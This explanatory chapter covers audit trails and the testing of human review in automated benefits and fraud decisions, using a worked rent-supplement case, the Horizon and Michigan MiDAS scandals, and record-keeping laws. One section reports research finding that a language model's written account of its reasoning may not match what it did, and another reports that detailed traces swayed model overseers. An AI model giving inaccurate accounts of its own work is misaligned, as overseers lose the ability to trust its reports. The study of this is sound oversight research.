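| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and authority | Rent supplement claim 20417; caseworker 118, authorised to decide under regulation 9 |
| Input values | Pay of 1,380 (December), 1,380 (January) and 2,760 (February); source: tax authority, from the employer's reports; February report dated 3 March; copied 10 March, 02:14 |
| Received but not used | Landlord's letter, 9 March; no matching field |
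| Versions | Claims software 4.2; income rules 12; fraud model 3.1; screen layout 7 |
| Intermediate outputs | 10 March, 02:15: average income 1,840; fraud score 71, including 25 points from a data-matching flag; recommendation to refuse and refer; draft refusal letter |
| Displayed | 17 March, 10:02: pay figures, average and list of attachments; 10:09: score with its components, and recommendation |
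| Opened | 10:03: February pay record; 10:05: landlord's letter; 10:10: note closing the flag; draft letter not opened |
| Provisional view | 10:07: "February pay looks doubled. If so, she qualifies." |
| Correction before the decision | 10:21: February pay changed from 2,760 to 1,380; source: school payroll office, by phone; new average 1,380 |
| Decision | 10:24: supplement awarded; departure from the recommendation; draft refusal cancelled |
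| Reasons | "The school sent its February payroll file twice. Its payroll office confirmed pay of 1,380, so the average is 1,380 and Ms Tully meets the income test." |
| Later corrections | 24 March: data team removed the closed flag; new fraud score 46 |

The original figure of 2,760 stays in the record after the correction, so a reviewer can still see why the system recommended refusal. The software can fill in most of the table. The official types the provisional view, the correction and the reasons, and she would have to write the reasons anyway.

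Tully's letter can be much shorter. The Ombudsman's guide allows a letter to omit a complicated calculation that may not help the recipient, provided that the audit trail shows every element and the office supplies the trail on request. Officials may edit the letter for clarity, but they should not be able to edit the trail.

### Running a past case again

If the office has kept the original data and the right versions, it can rerun an old case. Suppose version 12 of the income rules counted the 90 that Peter Osei's employer reimbursed for train fares, and version 13 excludes reimbursements.

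| Data | Rules | Average | What the office learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Version 12 | 1,520 | The record is complete enough to reproduce the result |
| Original | Version 13 | 1,490 | The missing exclusion changed the outcome |

If the first run produced any figure other than 1,520, the record would be missing an input or a change to the software, and the office shouldn't rely on the record until someone had found out which. The second run works only if the stored pay record lists the reimbursement separately. If it does, the office can run version 13 on every claim it refused under version 12 to find other people with reimbursed fares before they appeal.

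Tully's case needs a different comparison because the error was in the data rather than the rules. The office keeps version 12 and replaces only the February figure.

Officials also need old versions of the rules for new decisions. If the limit rises from 1,500 to 1,550 on 1 April and an official decides in May on a claim for March, the March limit still applies. The Ombudsman's guide therefore advises agencies that process backdated decisions to keep earlier versions of the rules working. Each version needs two dates, the date the rule took effect in law and the date the office installed it. If the office didn't install the new limit until 20 April, it can use those dates to identify which April refusals it has to check.

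### Why a language model may give a different answer

A language model may summarize the same information differently each time, whereas a program that averages three pay figures always gives the same result. The model builds text piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software then usually picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and a different pick in the first sentence can change everything after it. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software makes an unlikely pick.

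Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable next piece of text each time, but this doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers can round the same calculation slightly differently, which can change the choice when two pieces are almost equally probable. The supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of the review.

Models differ greatly in how often they change their decisions when given the same prompt again. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models identical prompts three times each and asked them to accept or reject a recommendation. Two models changed their decision between runs in about 1% of cases, and another did so in 16.8%.

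The office therefore has to store the output itself, word for word. To let a reviewer understand where it came from, the office should also store:

- the full instructions, including any that the software adds to the official's request
- the documents or passages that the model received
- the exact model version and its settings
- any searches the model ran or tools it used, with the results
- the official's edits, alongside the original draft

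Some systems also produce a written account of how the model reached its answer, but Chen and colleagues warn that this account may not match what the model did. The sentence "I checked the payslips" is therefore weak evidence that the model used them. The software's log of the files it passed to the model is much better evidence.

Running the prompt again is still useful as a test. If 20 out of 50 new summaries of the asylum applicant's interview omit the detention he mentioned on page 38, the tool has a recurring weakness, and the Home Office should look for the same omission in other cases.

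### Detecting changes to the record

Even if officials can't edit the trail, a database administrator or the supplier often can. A *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, makes such changes detectable. In a *hash chain*, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so a change to one entry affects all the later fingerprints.

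A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the figure in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain below starts from 123, so the first fingerprint comes from 123 × 7 + 2,760 = 3,621, which gives 621. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first figure to 1,380 to hide that the office used the wrong figure.

| Entry | Figure | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
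|---|---|---|---|
| February pay received | 2,760 | 621 | 241 |
| Average computed | 1,840 | 187 | 527 |
| February pay corrected | 1,380 | 689 | 069 |
| Average recomputed | 1,380 | 203 | 863 |

If the person changes only the figure, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get 241 where the record has 621. A more careful person could make the chain consistent again by recalculating all of it. The office should therefore send the latest fingerprint every day to an outside body, such as the national audit office. An auditor who has 203 on file will notice that the chain now ends in 863.

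The toy version is easy to cheat, since adding exactly 1,000 to a figure leaves the last three digits unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which compute the fingerprint from the whole text of an entry. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint.

A chain can't show that an entry was true when it was made, so it would have preserved the school's duplicate payment unchanged. It also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

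### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999, the UK Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the Fujitsu group, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches and had to cover any shortfall for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money or prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

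Horizon kept detailed audit data, but Fujitsu held it. The Post Office had to request extracts and often prosecuted without them, while sub-postmasters could see only their branch's limited reports. For most of this period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge a shortfall therefore needed evidence from records that she couldn't obtain.

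About 550 claimants sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors, which the claimants' lawyers obtained only during the litigation. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton* and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose evidence. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

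A hash chain would not have prevented this. It could have exposed changes to stored entries, but a false entry written by a bug would have received a valid fingerprint like any other. The sub-postmasters needed someone independent to examine the software, its known faults and the full transaction data together.

A benefits office can secure that access in its contract with the supplier. An earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive on automated decisions required suppliers of proprietary software to give the department every released version. The government also kept the right to test those versions for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine them. Tully's office should also demand the list of known faults, with the dates when each was active.

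### Reviewable automated decision-making

The trail for a single claim can't show why the office bought a fraud score, or which past claims the designers counted as fraud. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, treats an automated decision as part of a long process that involves both people and software, begins well before the system receives a case, and continues after the decision. An explanation of the model covers only a small part of that process, so it often gives a regulator or court too little information to judge whether the decision was lawful.

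They borrow their alternative from administrative law, where judges review how an official reached a decision as well as its outcome. An organisation would divide the process into stages and work out what records a reviewer would need from each. The stages are commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. In Tully's office, the records might include:

- from commissioning, the purpose of the fraud score and the uses that the office ruled out
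- from model building, the past claims used in training and the test results
- from decision-making, entries like the one for Tully's claim
- from investigation, earlier audits and complaints, and what the office changed afterwards

If officials start using the score to judge hardship, a reviewer can check the commissioning record and see that the office did not buy it for that purpose. An explanation of how the model calculated 71 would not include this.

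Cobbe, Lee and Singh ask organisations to keep records that suit the context and the people who will use them, rather than to record everything, since a tribunal and a software engineer need different information. This approach is practical, but it lets the organisation under review decide much of what to record, and it may prefer not to document an awkward test result. A legal duty to keep particular records would limit that choice.

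### Logging duties in Brazil, the EU and Canada

Brazil's court rules make AI results non-binding and require courts to document their use of AI. Article 19 of the 2025 resolution from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça requires the court's internal system to record automatically when generative AI helps draft a ruling. Under Article 21, the main screen of court software must list the AI models in use, with their versions. Courts must update the list at least once a year, or whenever a model changes significantly. The usage logs must also label anything that AI produced.

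Even with these duties, a reviewer may be unable to tell which version drafted a particular ruling, because the list covers the models in use now and the label need only record that AI was involved. The supplier may also have no record of the prompts, because Article 20 requires contracts with language model suppliers to include the option of not storing them or of deleting them. This option protects confidential material on the supplier's computers, but a court that uses it should keep its own copy of any prompt that contributed to a ruling.

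Article 27 requires courts to keep a copy of each dataset behind the relevant versions of a model. A court may set a schedule for deleting datasets that are too large to keep for long, but it must keep each one for at least a year after it becomes obsolete or changes. The article covers data for developing AI, so a similar rule in a benefits office would preserve the past claims that trained the fraud model, but not Tully's February pay.

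The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these logs to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists fields only for certain biometric systems, which must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A benefits office can use that list as a model, but the Act doesn't prescribe fields for a fraud score.

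An organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the matching duty for providers. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and other laws may set a different one. Six months would be far too short for benefits, since schemes such as Robodebt have reopened payments from several years earlier. An office should keep the full record for as long as it can reopen the decision or the claimant can challenge it. Like the other rules for benefits systems, these duties apply from December 2027.

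Canada asks the most detailed questions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes about a dozen on record-keeping. Departments must answer whether the audit trail:

- traces the legal authority for the decision
- captures every recommendation or decision that the system makes
- identifies precisely which version of the system was used
- shows who the authorised decision-maker is
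- records changes to how the system works

A separate question covers whether there is a process to log overrides. Another covers whether the system bases its result on all the information the client provided. That question should make a department think about letters that have no matching field.

Departments answer these questions when they design the system and again before they start using it, but answering "no" doesn't stop them from using it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) counts the answers towards a mitigation score with a maximum of 77. A department that reaches 80% of the maximum gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. It can therefore lose about 15 points, for example by not logging overrides, and still get the reduction.

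The reduction can also change how much human involvement the directive requires. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 169 for risk, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The reduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II, where it may decide alone. Good record-keeping can therefore help a department remove the requirement for an official to make the final decision, even though the records were meant to cover that official's actions.

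None of these provisions mentions what the screen displayed or which documents the official opened. An office that wants to know whether its officials could see the right information has to record these details itself.

### What an "opened" entry proves

An official who opened the landlord's letter at 10:05 didn't necessarily read it. How long the letter stayed open is weak evidence too, because the official could have spent six minutes reading carefully or on a phone call about something else.

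An auditor can use the log to rule out a proper review much more confidently than to confirm one. If the log shows that nobody opened the letter, the official can't have considered what it contained unless she had a paper copy or heard about it from a colleague.

Specific reasons help fill this gap. If an official writes that the landlord wants Osei out by 30 April, she must have learned the date somewhere, and the log shows that she had the letter open two minutes earlier. The date is better evidence that she considered the letter than the log alone, though she could have copied it without weighing the letter properly. Software that forces officials to open every document before deciding would weaken this evidence, because every log would look the same.

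### When more detail leads to worse checking

A longer record can also affect the judgement of whoever checks it. Chen and colleagues tested this on language models that oversee the work of other models. Five overseers made 4,551 usable judgements of restaurant recommendations across 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service, or broke one. The overseers always had the reviews that revealed any error.

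The researchers varied only the *procedural trace*, a written account of the checks that the first model had supposedly made. Some versions had no trace, while others had one that listed every requirement as verified. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the trace. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, wrong rejections of correct recommendations rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one.

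The overseers varied widely around these averages. One increased its rejections of correct recommendations from 58% to 96%, and was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Two others changed much less. Naming the restaurant in each review sharply reduced the wrong rejections, although three of the five models still made more of them as the traces became more detailed.

The experiment had no human overseers, so it doesn't show how officials react to long audit trails. Officials could even react in the opposite way, since Chen and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely too much on a system. The traces were also claims written from a template, unlike a log that software produces as events happen.

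Given this result, an office that uses one model to check another's drafts should label each piece of evidence with the person and period it concerns, and count how often the checking model rejects correct work. For human reviewers, it makes sense to put a one-page summary like the entry for Tully before the full log, with links to the details. This second recommendation is based on reviewers' limited time, which the experiment didn't test.

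### The privacy of staff and claimants

A log that shows when an official opened each document also shows how fast she works and when she takes breaks. A manager could use it to rank staff, and officials who expected this might click through documents to look thorough. The office can reduce the risk by recording case events but not every keystroke, and by letting auditors see individual logs but managers only totals. It should tell staff what the log contains and who can read it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers who will be subject to a high-risk system, but whether this covers an official who only uses one is unclear.

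Claimants have more to lose. Tully's record contains her pay, her landlord's threat and an old suspicion about her brother, who never applied for anything. Deleting the suspicion from the fraud model does little good if another system later reads it from the log. The office should therefore let people consult the log for reviews, appeals and audits, but bar other systems from using it as a source of data about claimants.

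Logging can also protect claimants' privacy. The Ombudsman's checklist includes a record of who has viewed private documents, which would expose an official who looked up a neighbour's file out of curiosity.

When the retention period ends, the office has to delete the personal details without breaking the hash chain. It can do this by keeping the details in a separate store and putting only their fingerprint in the chain. If the fingerprint were calculated from a pay figure alone, a computer could quickly find the figure by trying every plausible amount. The program should therefore add a long random number to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and the office should delete that number along with the details.

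## Testing whether the review is real

The log for Joan Tully's claim can show that an official opened her pay record, but not whether the official would notice a doubled figure in the next file. To test that, an auditor has to know how often the system is wrong and how many of its mistakes officials catch. Most offices start with the departure rate because it is easy to count.

### Why a departure rate means little on its own

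Suppose Tully's office reviews 2,000 income tests in three months, and officials depart from the output in 20 of them, or 1%. If 8% of the outputs are wrong, the 2,000 cases contain 160 errors. Even if all 20 departures are right, officials catch only 12.5% of the errors, and at least 140 wrong results go out with an official's name on them.

The same 20 departures would mean something quite different with a more accurate system:

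| System's error rate | Wrong outputs in 2,000 cases | Largest share of errors that 20 departures could correct | Fewest departures that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 160 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

An auditor can get the upper limit by dividing the departure rate by the error rate. The true figure may be lower, because officials could have made all 20 departures in files where the system was right. The calculation suits the income test, where each output is either right or wrong. The auditor should leave out awards under the hardship power, because the system doesn't assess hardship.

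Frequent agreement is therefore a reason to look further. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises early advice from the UK regulator, which told organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Officials who check every payslip and agree each time can still demonstrate that they have done so.

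A departure rate is also easy to manipulate. If managers set a target, officials can change a payment date or a sentence in the letter and record a departure, so the office should count only changes to the outcome. The rate can also be too low, because it misses cases where officials steer the answers before the system produces its result, as Polish employment counsellors did.

### Deciding a random sample again

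An office can estimate its system's error rate by having other officials decide some cases again, as the council could with its homelessness tool. The auditor draws 200 of the 2,000 cases at random, hides the system's output and the first official's decision from them, and then compares all three results.

Suppose the second officials find that 16 of the 200 outputs were wrong, which is 8%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so the auditor should report a *95% interval*, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Here the interval is about 5% to 13%, so the full 2,000 cases probably contain between 100 and 250 errors. The 20 departures could have corrected at most 20% of the errors if there were 100 and 8% if there were 250, so officials are missing most of the errors in either case.

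The sample is much less useful for measuring how well officials catch errors, because it contains so few errors. If the first officials had corrected 2 of the 16, their catch rate would be 12.5%, with a confidence interval from about 3.5% to 36%.

Two officials can disagree without either making an error. Under the hardship power, one could lawfully pay Peter Osei and the other refuse. For bound decisions, a third person should settle the disagreement by checking the payslips and the regulations. For discretionary ones, the auditor can check whether both officials considered the relevant facts and gave reasons that the law allows.

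Agreement between two officials can also mislead, because officials trained from the same manual will both count Osei's train fares as income if the manual lists them as income. Someone therefore has to compare the manual with the regulations. An office can also spoil the test by letting team leaders choose the files, or by giving the second official a file that still shows the draft refusal letter. The auditor should draw the sample and remove the earlier outputs from the files.

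### Planting errors

Since real errors are scarce, the office can plant known ones. It copies closed cases, changes the names, puts one mistake in each, and mixes them into the officials' normal work. One file might contain a doubled pay figure, another a flag that still adds points after being closed, and another a letter that contradicts the recommendation. The software must stop these files before any payment or letter goes out.

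Suppose officials catch 15 of 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 25%. A common way to calculate the 95% interval is the Wilson method, where *p* is the catch rate (0.25), *n* is the number of tests (60) and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95%:

- Centre: (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.282 ÷ 1.064 = 0.265
- Half-width: z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.114 ÷ 1.064 = 0.107

The interval runs from 0.265 − 0.107 to 0.265 + 0.107, or roughly 16% to 37%. Sixty tests are enough to show that officials miss most planted errors, but too few to distinguish a team that catches 20% from one that catches 30%. With 240 tests and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 20% to 31%. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If three officials handled all 60 files, the uncertainty about the whole office would be larger than the formula gives.

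An official who rejected every output would catch all 60 errors. The office therefore also needs to send officials files with correct outputs and count how many of those outputs they overturn. The planted errors should include some that favour the claimant and some that go against them.

The result depends heavily on which errors the office plants. A manager who wants a good score can plant errors that almost anyone would notice, such as pay of 99,999 a month. Officials may also recognise test files by their odd names or missing attachments, and warn each other. In the example, officials caught 25% of planted errors, but their departures could have corrected at most 12.5% of the real ones. Both figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance, but the auditor should check whether the planted errors were too easy to catch.

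Results for each type of error are more useful than the total. If officials catch 12 of 20 doubled payments but none of 20 closed flags, the screen probably doesn't show what the score contains, and more training on automation bias won't help. Officials should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests. If managers use the results to punish individuals, officials will spend their time looking for the test files.

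### Review time and differences between officials

Very short reviews are easier to interpret than long ones. If a careful colleague needs at least two minutes to compare three pay figures with the payslips, an official who approved 50 files in ten minutes didn't check them all. A long review time proves little, and staff who know they are being timed can leave files open.

Averages can hide the files that nobody reviewed. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, describes a tool that rates job applicants red, amber or green. A manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score. The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring applicants.

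If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 40 green applications and 20 seconds on each of 60 red ones, the average is 4.2 minutes, which looks reasonable. In a benefits office, the auditor should calculate the average review time separately for claims the system recommends paying and claims it recommends refusing.

Differences between officials need similar care. If ten officials each handle 200 of the 2,000 cases and depart at the overall rate of 1%, each will make two departures on average. Each has a 13% probability of making none by chance alone, so one or two of the ten probably will. Nine departures by one official would be much more unusual. She may handle the shift workers, whose pay the system often gets wrong, or she may be rejecting sound outputs.

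Comparing officials' departure rates is fair only if the office distributes cases at random or adjusts for the kinds of case each official gets. Even then, a wide spread in the rates doesn't show which officials are right. In the American bail study, the better and worse judges departed about equally often. A narrow spread can result from good training or from everyone clicking "confirm". Publishing a ranking of officials would also encourage them to copy the average, so the auditor should use unusual rates to choose files for a second decision.

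### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's review of its unemployment fraud cases is a rare example of an office deciding thousands of cases again. From October 2013, a computer system called MiDAS identified suspected fraud by unemployment claimants and often made the finding itself. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The state's unemployment agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015.

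*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the final results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| | Resolved by computer | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |
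| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

News reports often give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator had been involved, which suggests that investigators may have prevented some false findings. But the agency probably didn't refer cases to them at random, so they may have received cases that were stronger or easier to check. Even with an investigator involved, 44% of fraud findings were later reversed, so the process can hardly count as a working safeguard.

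The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The percentages therefore measure how often fraud findings were reversed, and are little guide to how often the overpayments were real.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, helps to explain why people missed so much. The agency had reviewed 14,454 cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals (about 4,950 cases, or a third of all those reviewed), it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged pay over a year.

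The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. The agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't. Some of these reversals therefore show only that the agency couldn't prove fraud, not that the claimant had reported everything correctly. Still, the staff who handled the cases had accepted the averages. If an auditor had asked other staff to decide the same cases again under the same rules, they would probably have reached the same decisions.

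In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got information it hadn't had before. A second official who works only from the file would miss such cases, so the re-decision should include a call to the claimant in at least some of the sampled cases.

"Staff involvement" could also mean less than it seems. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes cases with staff involvement as ones that the computer identified first and that later included contact with the claimant. The state's Auditor General examined how the agency asked claimants for information. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes passages of the audit describing a form that asked only whether the person had intentionally given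 false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. Someone who answered "no" to the first question and said they needed the money could still be found to have committed fraud.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Appeals would have uncovered only a small part of the problem in Michigan. Of the fraud cases from the same period, 4,955, or about 7% of the total, went to appeal. The agency's later review reversed some 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed.

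Some people don't appeal because they never learn of the decision. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described a claimant, Teddy Broe, who said he had missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds before it eventually decided in his favour and returned the money. The court held, four to three, that claimants could seek damages for the alleged denial of due process.

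The success rate of appeals also depends on who appeals. WDET's *Levin* reports that the Auditor General found the computer wrong in more than 90% of the fraud cases that people appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of all the appeal cases they handled in the year to September 2016. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for the cases that people didn't appeal, because people with strong evidence or a lawyer are more likely to challenge a decision.

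A reversal doesn't prove that the official reviewed the file badly, since hearings often bring out facts the agency didn't have. An office can also lower its reversal rate by conceding strong appeals before the hearing or by making it harder to appeal. The auditor should count concessions alongside reversals and check why each decision changed. Appeal results also arrive late. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015.

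### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

If reviews fail this often, treating them as the main safeguard may be a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that the policies share two flaws.

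The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They struggle to tell when a computed result is wrong, and tend to override good advice and follow bad advice. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green sees a deeper difficulty in that an agency usually adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the quality of its predictions.

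The second flaw is that promising human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe to use. Green argues that if officials constantly need to override a tool, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The promise also shifts blame onto the people who use the tool. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers were mainly responsible, since they had chosen to put the tool into use.

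Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify in writing that a tool is suitable before adopting it. It would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous tests support the tool. In Tully's office, a well-tested program could apply the income test with little human involvement, while an untested eviction predictor should have no part in hardship decisions.

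If an agency wants people to oversee the tool, it must also show that they can do so. Green suggests running experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the tool, and monitoring it after launch. The agency would publish its justification, and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

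### Replies, and evidence from 2025 and 2026

One reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, whereas an official checking Tully's February pay only has to find out what the school paid her. But Michigan's investigators were also dealing with past wages and still accepted thousands of averaged figures, which is a reason not to rely too much on this distinction.

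A second reply is that officials fail partly because of conditions an office can change. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, a case Green acknowledges, caught many false scores when they could open the families' records. Green also accepts that some designs help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the computed one, and calls the possible improvement "an open empirical question". The 2025 study of the Polish profiling system also found causes beyond the limits of individual attention. But the bail study published the same year supports Green on prediction, since 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

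Putting all the scrutiny before launch also faces a legal objection. An authority with discretion has to consider a landlord's letter that arrives in March, and an approval given in January can't take account of it. Green doesn't propose to abolish individual review, so an office can reasonably require both scrutiny before launch and review of each case.

The ICO's evidence is closer to Green's view. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, about 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% had no oversight. The same assessment finds that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

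The recruitment findings show how both can be true, because employers who said their tools only supported decisions often let the tools decide. Neither source gives a failure rate for public bodies, since the survey covered many uses of AI besides decisions about people, and the recruitment findings come from a small group of employers. The two sources are still a good reason for an auditor not to accept an office's own description of its reviews.

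Green's proposal also has a weakness, because the agency that wants the tool would write the justification and run the experiments. It could choose easy test cases, just as a manager can plant easy errors, and a busy council might approve a long technical report without questioning it. An outside auditor could choose the test cases instead. If officials caught only 15 of 60 errors before launch, the office would have to drop the tool, or improve the tool or the review before deciding real tenants' cases.
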